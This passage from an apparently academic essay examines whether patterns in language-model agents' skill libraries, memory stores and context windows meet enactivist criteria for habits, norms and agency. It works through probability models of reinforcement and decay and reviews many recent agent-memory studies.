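An old skill can also gain influence when new ones build on it. If ten of Voyager's programs call the one for mining wood, that program runs whenever any of the ten does. *SkillPyramid* (2026) links each new skill to the earlier skills it reuses. *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself add links, for example to record that one skill requires another. A search that finds one skill then also returns the skills linked to it.

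When Bai and colleagues repeated 316 searches with 27 such links added, the average number of relevant skills per search rose from 1.92 to 1.98. An agent that could edit the links solved 94 of 140 household tasks, compared with 89 for one that couldn't. That difference could easily be due to chance. The links also reflect what the agent has learned about its skills, not how often it has used them.

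### Two equally good skills

Suppose an agent has two equally good skills, A and B, for the same kind of task, and one stored record of each. For each task, it picks a record at random, uses the skill in it, and adds another record of that skill. Once it has *a* records of A and *b* records of B, the chance that it uses A next is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The agent uses A for the first two tasks with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. It uses B for both with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for using each once. More generally, any particular sequence of n tasks with k uses of A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so

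P(k uses of A in n tasks) = 1/(n + 1)

for every k from 0 to n. In the long run, A's share of the uses settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn.

If the agent tossed a coin each time, the probability that A would get between 40 and 60 of the first 100 uses would be about 96%. With the growing store of records, it is only 21%.

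The early choices matter most. The first use raises one skill's share of the records from 1/2 to 2/3, while the thousandth use hardly changes the shares. If A happens to get eight of the first ten uses, its final share will be 75% on average, even though B is just as good.

Deleting records makes the outcome more extreme. Suppose the store holds only 20 records, ten of each skill, and the software deletes one at random whenever the agent adds one. Eventually, after about 280 uses on average, one skill loses its last record, and the agent can never choose it again. The two skills are equally likely to disappear.

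Now suppose that nothing fades, but the agent adds a record only when the skill succeeds. If A succeeds with probability p and B with a lower probability q, the next new record is of A with probability

ap / (ap + bq)

which is more than A's present share of the records. A therefore takes over in the long run, whatever happened early on. But it can take a very long time, because b grows roughly as a^(q/p). With success rates of 80% and 60%, B would typically still have about 32 records when A had 100, and about 1,000 when A had 10,000. Luck in the first few tasks can make B's number much larger or smaller.

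This also assumes that someone can tell success from failure. If the agent grades itself too generously, as Asadolahi and colleagues found, the skill that takes over may be one whose results only look better.

### Always taking the top-ranked skill

Many systems take the highest-ranked item instead of drawing one at random. If the agent in the example always uses the skill with more records and tosses a coin to break ties, the skill chosen by the first toss will have two records and the other will have one. The agent will then never use the other skill.

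Adding records only after success doesn't prevent this, because the first skill to succeed gets ahead and stays ahead. If two skills have success rates of 80% and 60%, the better one gets ahead first with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, the agent keeps using the worse one.

Ranking skills by success rate instead of the number of successes helps, because failures then lower a skill's rank. But the agent can still overlook a better skill. If an untried skill starts with a score of 0.5, a skill that works 60% of the time may stay above that score indefinitely, and the agent would then never discover that the untried skill works 80% of the time. A bonus for rarely tried items, like the one in MEMOIR, addresses this problem.

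Asadolahi and colleagues analyze a rule between these extremes, in which the chance of retrieving a record with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T). The designers choose T, which determines how much a difference in score matters. If one record's score is 0.1 higher than another's, the odds in its favor are 1.2 to 1 at T = 0.5, but about 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.01.

Real agents are more complicated than this example. Skill A may suit one task and skill B the next. Voyager retrieves five programs at once, so it would often retrieve both skills and leave the choice to GPT-4.

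### How often agents reuse skills

Some libraries contain many skills that the agent never retrieves again, so repeated retrieval can't strengthen them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems designed to build reusable tools for mathematics, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned. According to *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems.

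In Memento-Skills, the system reused skills more when the tasks were similar. The questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, have little in common, and during testing the system never used most of the skills it had refined in training. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are grouped by subject, and the system often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) records reuse in more detail. Its agent operates desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard. In GIMP, an image editor, the agent went through the same 26 tasks in each of 35 rounds. It started without any skills. After the fifth round, another model began writing skills for it and revising them between rounds. By the end, the library held 27 skills. The agent retrieved at least one skill in 82.4% of its attempts, and 43.3% of its retrievals were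 of a skill that had come from a different task.

Across four programs, the agent's average score after the first five rounds was 5.7 to 18.6 points higher than in a separate run without skills. But Hu and colleagues ran each condition only once per program. In the word processor, where the difference was 11.8 points, the agent was already ahead by 9.1 points while both libraries were still empty.

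*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, with feedback after each task. GPT-4o built a larger skill library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o kept writing skills for single tasks instead of combining related experience.

They also tested whether two newer agents needed a skill library. The agents' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.469 when they started afresh for each task, 0.585 when they kept their earlier context and feedback, and 0.582 when they also maintained a library. The earlier text in the context window apparently accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

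The averages don't show that results differed by type of task. Agents with a library did better in five of six comparisons on tasks with one exact answer, but worse in five of six on open-ended tasks. Guan and colleagues think skills may make an agent rely too much on solutions that worked before. That resembles the rigidity of a habit, but the agents may have followed a skill just as rigidly the first time they retrieved it.

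### Competition in large libraries

A skill that hasn't faded can still lose influence when the library gains similar ones. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), models always chose correctly from 20 skills that were clearly different. When the 20 included pairs of similar skills, accuracy fell by 18–30%.

Models differ widely in how many skills they can handle. *SkillCoach* (2026) added irrelevant skills to a library that at first contained only the right ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash began to choose noticeably worse when there were about 26 irrelevant skills, while another model didn't until there were about 194. In *Skill-Use* (2026), models with ten or more skills to choose from rarely picked the wrong one. When they failed to use the right skill, they nearly always used none.

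Larger skill libraries don't always hurt performance. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that agents performed almost the same with a growing collection of skills as with only those for the task at hand. However, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, concludes that retrieval from an unstructured list can get worse as the list grows.

Bad skills seem to do more lasting harm than unnecessary ones. According to *SkillFlow* (2026), mistakes in an agent's early skills can lower its performance long afterward, and small, well-revised libraries work better than large, fragmented ones. This is consistent with the two-skill example, where early choices are important, but the cause may simply be that nobody corrected the mistakes.

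### Retrieval is not influence

Hu and colleagues warn that their logs record which skills the agent retrieved, not whether it followed them. One skill explained how to add transparency to an image. The system revised this skill repeatedly, but the agent completed the task the skill came from in only 2 of 35 attempts. The agent may have been unable to carry out the instructions, however well they were written.

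Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, distinguishes between an agent seeing a skill's name, finding the skill in a search, loading its full text, following it, and succeeding. Each can happen without the next. A skill's name and description can also affect an agent that never loads the rest.

Comparing tasks where an agent retrieved a skill with tasks where it didn't is also misleading, because the agent decides when to retrieve. Zhang cites a study by Cho and Park in which agents succeeded more often on tasks where they retrieved a skill, but did even better on those same tasks with skills switched off. The agents had tended to retrieve skills for easier tasks.

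*SkillBrew* (2026) uses a more direct method. It reruns a task with one skill removed and everything else unchanged to test whether the result changes. A model then decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the skill. Repeating the removal test as an agent gains experience would show whether a skill's influence grows with use.

None of these studies isolates the effect of retrieving a skill on the chance of retrieving it again. Anand and colleagues come closest, but they studied facts instead of skills. They asked 1,905 questions about ten long conversations and measured how much of the relevant evidence was among the five memories retrieved for each question. The system found 58.8% of the evidence when it gave memories no credit for past usefulness. Giving credit added 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Giving credit and also favoring rarely tried memories added 1.1 points, or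 1.5 if the system gave credit only for confident answers.

In MEMOIR, the scoring formula guarantees that a credited memory ranks higher than it otherwise would. The experiment measured whether this helps the system find the right evidence, not how much each retrieval raises the chance of another. To measure that, one could give two copies of an agent the same two equally good skills, A and B, have one copy practice A and the other practice B, and then give both the same new tasks. If the library retrieves by similarity alone and practice leaves no new records, both copies should choose A equally often. If practice makes a skill more likely to be retrieved, each copy should choose the skill it practiced more often than the other copy does.

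## How the cases compare on reinforcement, decay and recovery

A skill gains influence through practice only if the library's software credits it for being used, while a repetition loop can strengthen itself without such a mechanism. The other cases also differ in which tests for an enactive habit they pass. This table covers the first four tests. "Untested" means the experiments described so far don't settle the question.

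| Case | Reinforcement | Decay | Loop through the world | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated robot | Yes: each visit strengthens the nodes nearby | Yes, as long as stronger nodes compete with unused ones | Yes: the room and the sensors affect which patterns last | Yes: the robot resumes its swing after a move |
| Repetition loops | Yes: in many loops, each copy makes another more likely | No: old copies stay in the context window | Barely: the words come back unchanged | Unclear: a strong loop is hard to interrupt at all |
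| Agents copying their own actions | Probably: back-and-forth moves outlasted the moves that started them | Only if old turns drop out of the window | Yes: each action affects what the agent observes next | Untested with the earlier actions left in place |
| Personas | Weak: drift starts early and hardly builds up | No: training and instructions last without use | Partly: users respond to the persona | Mostly through instructions or training, rarely through history |
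| Copies in conversation | Unclear: training explains most of the endings | No: earlier messages stay in the window | Barely: only another copy responds | Untested; paraphrase cycles return, but without lasting traces |
| Stored experience | Probably: agents copy stored errors and may store them again | Only if the store drops unused records | Yes: actions in the world produce the next records | Possible: an agent may relearn a deleted lesson |
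| Skill libraries | Only if use affects later retrieval | Only if the library removes inactive skills | Yes: a skill can fail in the game or program | Untested |

### Reinforcement without decay

Reinforcement is the easiest test to pass because a system only has to reread its own output and tend to copy it. Copying helps a model predict text, so training produces this tendency even when no one intends to create habits. The entries for personas and conversations are weak partly because the effect is hard to measure in those cases. Training and instructions often encourage the same behavior as the model's earlier replies.

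But a pattern that strengthens each time it is performed may not need to be performed to persist. A needle that keeps catching on a scratch in a vinyl record may deepen the scratch, but the scratch will be just as deep after the record has spent ten years in a cupboard. Egbert and Barandiaran distinguish plastic media, which keep the marks that behavior leaves, from elastic media, which tend to return to their original shape. A pattern can reinforce itself in either kind, but it needs repetition to last only in an elastic one. Decay is therefore the most informative of the four tests.

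A context window that holds the full history is plastic in this sense. If an agent runs the same search three times and then spends an hour on something else, the three searches remain in the window word for word. They disappear when the session ends or when software cuts the text, whether or not the agent has repeated the search since.

New text may still weaken the influence of old text by competing for the model's attention, which would be a mild form of decay. Egbert and Barandiaran expect their robot's habit to die out if something in the environment stops the robot from performing it. To measure decay in a language model agent, one could disable its most-used tool for 5, 20 or 100 rounds, then enable it again and count how often the agent goes back to it.

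### Sliding windows

A sliding window removes old turns automatically. Suppose a trace raises the chance of an action to 0.4 a round, the window holds six rounds, and the agent never performs the action without a trace of it in the window. The probability that the action doesn't recur before its trace drops out is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the chance of the action is 0.1 a round, that probability rises to 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

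In general, for a chance p per round and a window of w rounds, the pattern ends after any given performance with probability

L = (1 − p)ʷ

and the average number of further performances is (1 − L)/L. For a six-round window, this gives:

| Chance per round | Chance that the pattern ends before the next performance | Average number of further performances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 2.8 |
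| 0.1 | 53% | 0.9 |

A longer window lets the pattern persist with less frequent performance. With twelve rounds and a chance of 0.1 per round, L falls from 53% to 28%. With the full history, w has no limit and L approaches zero, so the action can recur after a gap of any length. In a real agent, the chance probably also rises with the number of traces in the window, which would make a frequent pattern more likely to persist than this calculation suggests and a rare one less likely.

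Each trace in a sliding window has a fixed lifetime, like a record that software deletes after thirty days. But performing the action writes a new trace, so the pattern can outlast any single trace. A record with an expiry date fails the decay test only if acting on it does not create a replacement. The best example of this renewal among the language-model cases is the agents that kept going back and forth in a maze long after their first moves had dropped out of the window.

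### Stores that grow and stores that delete

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes forgetting by age from forgetting by disuse. It adds that many systems avoid deleting memories when storage costs are not a serious concern. If nothing is deleted, newer records may outrank an old one, but the old one stays indefinitely and can still be retrieved when a task matches it.

Suppose the software deletes any record that goes 200 tasks without being retrieved, the rule that researchers tried on the agent with hospital records. The chance that a record is deleted before its next retrieval is 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) if one task in a hundred leads to the record's retrieval, and 82% if one in a thousand does.

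This resembles the sliding window, where the agent's own action writes each new trace, except that retrieval alone renews a record in the store, even if the agent then ignores it. Retrieval depends largely on which tasks people assign, so a wrong record about a common task could survive without influencing behavior. A pattern sustains itself only if acting on the record makes another retrieval more likely. This would happen if, for example, reinstalling a software library caused another fault of the same kind, so that the agent soon looked up its note again.

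Some stores fade more gradually. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, describe one that turns conversations into short facts. Each fact has a weight that starts at 1 and falls with every turn of conversation. Retrieval resets the weight to 1 and also slows its later decline. When the weight of an ordinary fact falls below 0.1, the software moves the fact out of the working tier and leaves it only in an archive. After k retrievals, this takes about

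T = 46 × e^(0.15k)

turns without another retrieval. The last column below assumes, for illustration, a 2% chance of retrieval on each turn:

| Retrievals so far | Turns before the fact leaves the working tier | Chance of no retrieval in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 46 | 39% |
| 5 | 97 | 14% |
| 10 | 206 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 925 | almost 0 |

Repeated use gradually makes a fact nearly permanent. Edogun and colleagues decided that facts about who the user is should not expire just because nobody mentions them, so those facts never fade.

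A fact that leaves the working tier can still be retrieved, because the system searches the archive for every question, and by default the weight plays no part in the ranking. But disuse can lower a fact's rank indirectly. The system combines several ranked lists, adding 1/(60 + r) to a fact's score for each list in which it has rank r. A fact in the working tier can appear in five lists, and an archived one in only three. Leaving aside a small bonus for matching the question's wording, an archived fact ranked first in all three would score 3/61, slightly less than a working fact ranked 41st in all five. Since only the top 20 facts reach the model, an unused fact could lose its influence while remaining in the archive.

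Edogun and colleagues tested the system on 1,985 questions, but they discarded the reinforcement from each question so that it would not affect later answers. This made the test repeatable, but the results don't show how reinforcement from use affects the system's answers.

*FadeMem* (2026) strengthens memories when the agent accesses them and prunes those that have become too weak or have gone unused for too long. It measures time in days, whereas Edogun and colleagues count turns, so if both systems were idle for a month, only the memories in *FadeMem* would fade. The robot's nodes also lose weight with time, regardless of what the robot does.

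In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose memories fade without a decay rate. When the agent finishes a piece of work, a model replaces the detailed messages with a summary. Later the model summarizes old summaries together with newer ones, so unused experience becomes more and more abstract. If the agent recalls something and works with it, that material enters the next summary along with what the agent has just learned. The original messages remain stored, and the agent can retrieve them by going back through the summaries level by level.

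The agent matched or beat six other systems on seven of eight measures, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of use. The design shows that a memory can lose prominence without a preset rate. But the originals remain, so a forgotten pattern could return in full.

The system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) also keeps everything in an archive, but it leaves outdated facts out of the text that the model reads. If a person changes jobs, for example, the system omits the earlier employer until a question about the past makes it relevant again. This keeps answers up to date, but it differs from decay through disuse because a trace can lose its influence when something replaces it, however often the agent used it before.

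### Forgetting by design

One might object that all this forgetting comes from engineers. They chose a window of six rounds or a limit of 200 tasks, and they could change these numbers at any time.

The same objection applies to the robot, so if it rules out one case, it rules out both. But the robot may be only a model of a habit, and a model of a habit need not be a habit. Similarly, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) argue in *The Enactive Approach* that a model of an autonomous system is no more an autonomous system than a fluid-dynamics model of a river is a river.

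The comparison with the river fits the robot better than it fits the agent. The robot's room and light exist only inside a simulation, but an agent that books a hotel makes a real booking, and nobody built the agent to represent something else. If it books the same hotel only because recent bookings are still in its context window, its behavior really depends on its own repetition. It might still lack the kind of fragility enactivists have in mind.

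That fragility is called precariousness. Di Paolo and Thompson add that a process isn't precarious if outside support alone can keep it going, and they suggest testing this by intervention. For example, changing a thermostat's setting changes the room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation, so of the two, only the power supply is necessary for regulation.

We can intervene on an agent's traces in the same way by stopping the agent from performing the pattern. In a store that only grows, the record remains because the disk holds it. In a six-round window, the last trace is gone after six rounds, and nothing is left to sustain the pattern. This result doesn't depend on who chose the number six or whether an engineer could change it. Di Paolo and Thompson say that such dependencies hold in given circumstances, and the circumstance here is a six-round window.

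They would not accept this as full precariousness, which they call an "unavoidable aspect of materiality". In their view, a decay function can model precariousness only in part, because in a truly autonomous system, whatever plays that role would itself be precarious. A cell's metabolism has to keep renewing the parts that do the renewing, but the code that trims a context window doesn't depend on anything the agent does. *Making Sense of Sense Making* (2012) likewise defines an autonomous system as thermodynamically open, meaning it exchanges energy with its surroundings.

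Disks fail and servers need electricity, but this fragility doesn't make the survival of the traces discussed here depend on their use. A power cut affects used and unused traces alike, and repeating a search does nothing to maintain the power supply. Some philosophers have suggested that a computing machine could come close to precariousness if its computations had to secure its own energy supply.

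Di Paolo and Thompson are cautious about whether precariousness must be material. They say a full model of autonomy may require a material system with the right organization, and that computers do not typically work this way. Beer and Di Paolo treat thermodynamic fragility as only one of three types of precariousness, so "precarious" can refer to different properties.

Egbert and Barandiaran's definition of a habit requires only that the pattern and its mechanism stabilize each other, and doesn't mention energy. A pattern in a sliding window can meet that requirement, so it passes the decay test. This doesn't mean the agent is autonomous in the way a bacterium is.

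### Does text count as an environment?

One could call a model's context window part of its environment, since it lies outside the weights, lasts from one step to the next, and contains text that other people can change. But a repetition loop seems to involve much less of the outside world than a footpath does.

The difference is in what happens between writing and reading. Let *a* be what the model writes and *o* what it reads next. With text fed straight back,

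o = a

With a tool,

o = E(a, s)

where s is the state of the file, website or program and E describes how it responds. The loop passes through a world to the extent that o depends on s.

The robot's surroundings helped determine which movements became habits, but a sentence the model writes returns to it as input regardless of content. Apart from chance, only the model's own tendencies determine whether it writes the sentence again.

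*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies marks that an agent leaves in its surroundings. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. For example, a folded corner shows a reader that the page was once unfolded. By a similar standard, a transcript is an excellent record of the past. This shows only that text can serve as external memory, because a record can be perfectly informative even if nothing responds to what the agent writes.

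In one experiment, a simple learning agent had to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. The agent left a path that gradually faded, and it received no reward for following this path. An agent with 256 adjustable weights per action did at least as well with the path as a larger agent did without it, so the path substituted for some internal memory.

This experiment has both a loop through the world and decay, but Martin and colleagues measured how well the agents reached the goal, not whether taking a route made an agent more likely to take it again. The agents' weights also changed as they learned, so if a route did become more frequent, the trail might not be the reason.

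A coding agent could leave a similar trail in its files. Suppose it names its functions in an unusual way. In a new session, with an empty context window, it reads the existing code and continues the scheme to keep the code consistent. Its own earlier work, stored in the project, would then sustain the pattern. A failed test or a colleague who renames the functions could also change the pattern. Among possible language-model habits, this one would be closest to the footpath, but the studies of agents discussed so far did not test for it.

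A diary file that only the agent reads and writes adds little feedback from the outside world, so it is little more than an extension of the agent's context window. A record of an attempted purchase adds more, because it includes the shop's response. Conversations fall somewhere between these cases. A user can get bored with a persona or encourage it, while a second copy of the same model responds with the same tendencies as the first.

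### Returning and regulating

Recovering from a disturbance is not enough to make a system adaptive, since even a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl. *The Problem of Meaning* quotes Di Paolo's full definition of adaptivity. When an adaptive system is close enough to the limits within which it can survive, it distinguishes changes that would take it toward those limits from changes that would take it away from them, and acts to turn the first kind into the second.

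A pattern in a six-round window is lost when its last trace drops out. If the chance of the action stays at 0.4 in every round, the agent is no more likely to act as that moment approaches, and the probability of losing the pattern is about 5%. If the chance instead rises to 0.9 in the sixth round, that probability falls to 0.6⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.8%. To respond this way, the agent would need some sign that the trace was about to disappear, which a plain sliding window doesn't provide.

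None of the language-model cases clearly shows this kind of regulation. In repetition loops, the tendency to continue is usually strongest after many copies, and a loop that has barely begun gets no extra reinforcement. An agent can relearn a deleted lesson because its old records still support it, without detecting that the lesson was gone, so this isn't regulation either.

OpenClaw comes somewhat closer because an approaching limit does trigger an action that preserves traces: the agent is prompted to save important information before a compaction. But the software provides the trigger, and the agent saves what seems useful for its work. Egbert and Barandiaran distinguish a habit's own ability to persist from its effect on how well the robot copes. OpenClaw's prompt helps the agent cope, but it helps a habit persist only if the agent happens to write that habit down.

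## Whether a self-sustaining trace sets a norm, and for whom

When OpenClaw prompts an agent to save important information before a compaction, the user and the designers may each have a view of what is important. The fifth test for an enactive habit instead requires a standard that comes from what the pattern itself needs in order to continue. Enactivists usually treat such standards as part of a theory of agency, and Barandiaran and Almendros apply that theory to language models.

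### Three conditions for agency

Definitions of agency in robotics, philosophy and psychology share a core, which Barandiaran and Almendros sum up as "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". Following a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, they divide it into three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
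- Normativity: what the system needs in order to continue makes some things good for it and others bad.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and it regulates them by its own norms.

The bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions. The asymmetry condition is needed because a system can benefit from something it didn't do. If a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits by the patient's own standards, but only the nurse has acted.

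According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model lacks individuality because people build it and keep it running, and what it writes has no effect on its weights. They add that it is hard to say what the individual would be, since the text changes but does nothing by itself, the weights process the text but stay the same, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes.

A model also lacks norms of its own. Training adjusts its weights to reduce a measure of error, but engineers choose that measure, and it isn't used when the model runs. As a further sign, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that models can often find their mistakes when asked but don't notice them otherwise. This is less true of reasoning models, which often write "Wait" and correct themselves. But developers train that behavior by rewarding right answers, so the standard still comes from outside the model.

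The verdict on asymmetry is less clear-cut. A prompt sets the model going, and the model then moves toward an output much as a marble rolls downhill. But its output returns as input, and memory systems extend this feedback. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore allow that agents built on language models can partly escape their reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape they roll through". They still deny that these systems have agency, because a system without norms of its own has nothing to guide the rewriting.

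Their comparison with Leonard Shelby of *Memento* helps show why. Leonard's notes restore some of the agency he lost to amnesia. But he has a living body, and he remembers his wife's murder from before his injury, so he wants revenge whether or not he has read his notes. If someone deletes an agent's notes and instructions, the model is left with no particular goal.

### The pattern as the individual

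One could reply that we should assess the pattern rather than the model, just as a footpath is not a property of any one walker. Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari (2023), in *Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices*, leave room for this reply because they define the three conditions by how processes depend on one another, whatever the processes are made of. They hold that a network of habits can meet all three and don't rule out that some artificial systems could too.

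For them, individuality requires operational closure and precariousness. The agents' back-and-forth movement in the maze came close to meeting both requirements, since each move helped bring about later ones, and without new moves, every trace of the pattern would have dropped out of the six-turn window. The model and the maze came from outside the pattern, but that doesn't rule out individuality, since the bacterium's sugar also comes from outside. In a loose sense, then, the pattern was an individual.

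But a bacterium consists of many different processes that maintain one another, whereas the maze pattern is a single repeating process. Di Paolo and colleagues also suggest asking whether a component works differently when it is part of the system. A computer chip carries out different calculations for different programs but always works the same way, so one can separate it from the rest. This is also true of a language model, whose weights are the same whether or not the agent is stuck. The model is therefore better seen as a resource that the pattern depends on than as part of the pattern, which leaves little more than six turns of text in the pattern itself.

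If we count the pattern as an individual anyway, low temperature would be good for a repetition loop, and a penalty on repeated words would be bad for it. A persona would benefit from users who play along. The stored rule "always look in the fridge first" would benefit from tasks that succeed despite the detour. These benefits can come at the expense of the user, who may want a finished answer, a different tone, or a book fetched straight from the shelf.

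However, we could say the same of rust. Rust holds moisture against iron, which produces more rust, so damp air is "good" for rust and oil is "bad" for it. Here "good" and "bad" only describe what helps or hinders the spread of rust, so a pattern can persist by reinforcing itself without having a norm.

Regulation is missing. Di Paolo and colleagues illustrate the difference it makes with two traditional ways of building. To make lime mortar, workers burn limestone and add water, which starts a reaction that gives off heat for hours. The lime is very active, but it does nothing to keep the reaction going. The Khasi of northeastern India make bridges by guiding the roots of living trees across streams. To strengthen part of a bridge, they weigh the roots down with stones, and the tree responds to the tension by growing thicker there. The bridge is part of a living thing that maintains itself,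 and Di Paolo and colleagues regard it as an agent.

The language-model cases show no clear regulation, so they are more like the lime. A repetition loop, for example, may continue until it reaches the length limit, but it does nothing to avoid that limit.

### Bad habits and their neighbors

A habit that lasts is good by its own standard, so Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese judge it by its effect on a person's other habits. They cite the idea that an isolated habit would rigidly control behavior just to perpetuate itself. A network of habits is more flexible because some can change or be dropped to preserve the rest. Online gaming, for example, isn't bad in itself but becomes a bad habit if it keeps displacing housework, homework and friends.

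A repetition loop is not a bad habit in this sense, even though it displaces the answer that the situation called for. The user loses that answer, but the model's ability to answer lies in its weights, which the loop doesn't change, and the next conversation starts afresh. A gamer's friendships can suffer from neglect, whereas the loop has no neighboring habits that need to be performed in order to last.

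A stored rule could displace other rules that also depend on use. Suppose a household agent retrieves only a few rules per task, and the software deletes any rule that goes 200 tasks without being retrieved. To use invented numbers, a rule about checking shelves might normally come up in 2% of tasks. Its chance of going 200 tasks without retrieval is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If the fridge rule often takes its place, so that it comes up in only 0.5% of tasks, that chance rises to 37%. The fridge rule would then be destroying other rules, which is closer to a bad habit. But this would be bad for the agent only if the agent needed a workable set of rules, as a person needs a workable set of habits.

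Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe a simulation in which habits did depend on something like a bodily need. The robot had the same type of controller as Egbert and Barandiaran's, and it could sense its own simulated blood-sugar level. In several runs, only habits that kept blood sugar within healthy limits lasted, because a pattern can repeat only if the robot's interactions are reliable.

An agent could have a similar need if it could read its own computing budget and its actions could use up or replenish that budget. Patterns that exhausted the budget would end, but this wouldn't make the agent regulate them. People also have habits that damage their bodies for decades, and Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese say more work is needed to explain how unhealthy habits emerge.

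### Skills that support each other

A memory store might come closer to a network of habits if its skills helped to maintain one another. A definition from chemistry makes this idea more precise. Vieira and Gabora, in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, apply it to minds and AI. It concerns a set R of reactions that starts from a food set F, the materials that the environment supplies. Each reaction r turns reactants into products and has a set C(r) of possible catalysts, things that enable it. The set is self-supporting if, for every reaction r in R,

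C(r) ∩ (F ∪ products(R)) ≠ ∅

reactants(r) ⊆ closure_R(F)

The first line means that each reaction has at least one catalyst that is food or a product of the set. The second means that the set's own reactions can make everything they need from the food.

For a skill library, the food could be tasks and error messages, and each reaction could be writing or updating a skill. Suppose a coding agent has one skill for debugging and another for writing tests. It updates its debugging skill from the bugs it finds, and it needs tests to find them. It can't learn much about testing from programs that don't start, so it also needs debugging to update its testing skill. If the software deletes skills that have gone too long without an update, neither skill will last without the other.

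However, the definition is easy to satisfy, because food can also be a catalyst. The language model counts as food because it comes from outside, and it helps to write every skill. Any skills it could write from the tasks alone would therefore form a self-supporting set, even if they were as unrelated as debugging and cooking. Operational closure is stricter because it requires the skills to depend on each other. To check for it, one could delete the testing skill, prevent the agent from replacing it, and see whether the debugging skill eventually disappears too. One would then repeat the experiment, deleting the debugging skill instead.

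Voyager's library would not pass. Its complex programs need the program for mining wood, but that program stays in the library whether or not they run.

Even a closed network would need some way to balance its skills. Existing libraries mostly retire skills that fail at tasks, a standard that comes from designers or users. A library that kept skills according to how well they supported one another would have a standard closer to its own, which could conflict with the user's. For example, an agent whose skills were all for Python might recommend Python for every project. That alone would be an ordinary bias, but it would look more like regulation if the agent recommended Python more insistently as its Python skills came closer to deletion.

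Vieira and Gabora also apply the definition to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt without changing its weights. They propose that the prompt's examples serve as food and its instructions as catalysts. Together, these set off operations inside the model that enable one another. This set of operations dissolves when the prompt changes, and while it lasts, it serves the user's goals rather than maintaining a self. They conclude that current AI systems have a limited, task-bound form of self-support without lasting closure.

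This is an interpretation that their small experiments don't test. Two of the experiments simulated random networks. In the third, a tiny language model's attention became more focused during training, which doesn't show that its operations enable one another. When a language model computes a token, each block passes its results only to later blocks, so a cycle can form only once the model's output returns as input. A fixed list of examples doesn't sustain itself, because it stays in the context window only as long as someone keeps putting it there. An agent that treats its own replies as further examples is a better candidate.

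A short life would not rule out a norm, since some bacteria divide every twenty minutes. But Vieira and Gabora don't describe anything the set does to hold itself together when the prompt changes. They suggest future systems should detect their own inconsistencies and reorganize in response, which would be a step toward this kind of self-regulation.

### When a user keeps the trace

A chat history often lasts because a person keeps returning to it. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) examines this relationship from the person's side. When two people talk, each has their own norms, and the conversation can influence both. In a chat with a language model, only the user has "a stake, a body, a history", so the user has to supply all of the meaning. Cuffari and colleagues call this susceptive sense-making.

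Suppose someone opens the same chat every evening to complain about work, and the chatbot always replies with sympathy. This pattern may well be an enactive habit, but it is the user's habit. The saved chat is like the bare earth of the footpath. The habit can be good or bad for the user, since it affects their sleep, work and friendships.

Cuffari and colleagues worry about how little resistance chatbots offer. A friend might get tired of the complaints or disagree with them, and such friction helps people change. They mention press reports of marriages in which one partner worked through grievances with ChatGPT and reached a verdict before raising them with the other, but caution that nobody can interpret these cases with certainty.

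People also pick up ways of speaking from the machine. Cuffari and colleagues use "incorporation" to describe how a tool or a way of speaking becomes part of someone's repertoire, as a cane does for a blind person. They call the reverse "excorporation", as when someone trains an assistant on old emails so that it can answer new ones in the same style. The two could form a loop if the person started using phrases the assistant had introduced, and the person's next emails then gave the assistant more examples of them. They cite research suggesting that ChatGPT's vocabulary has entered people's speech, but this doesn't show that the whole loop occurs.

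They also say that these interactions happen only when a person prompts the model. This is true of ordinary chats but less so of agents. OpenClaw starts automated checks at set intervals, and in Szeider's experiment, agents without a task wrote notes to themselves for ten cycles. If nobody reads an agent's notes or replies to it, a pattern in those notes is hardly the user's habit, even though the user started the software.

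When the user and the agent both edit a file, it is harder to tell which of them sustains the behavior it describes. If the user undoes every edit that makes a persona less sarcastic, the user's taste is keeping the persona sarcastic. One could compare their contributions by giving one copy of the file to a different user and another to a different model, then seeing which copy's persona changes more. The model may matter less than expected, since Choi and colleagues found that a history can pass one model's way of working on to another.

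### When several agents share a store

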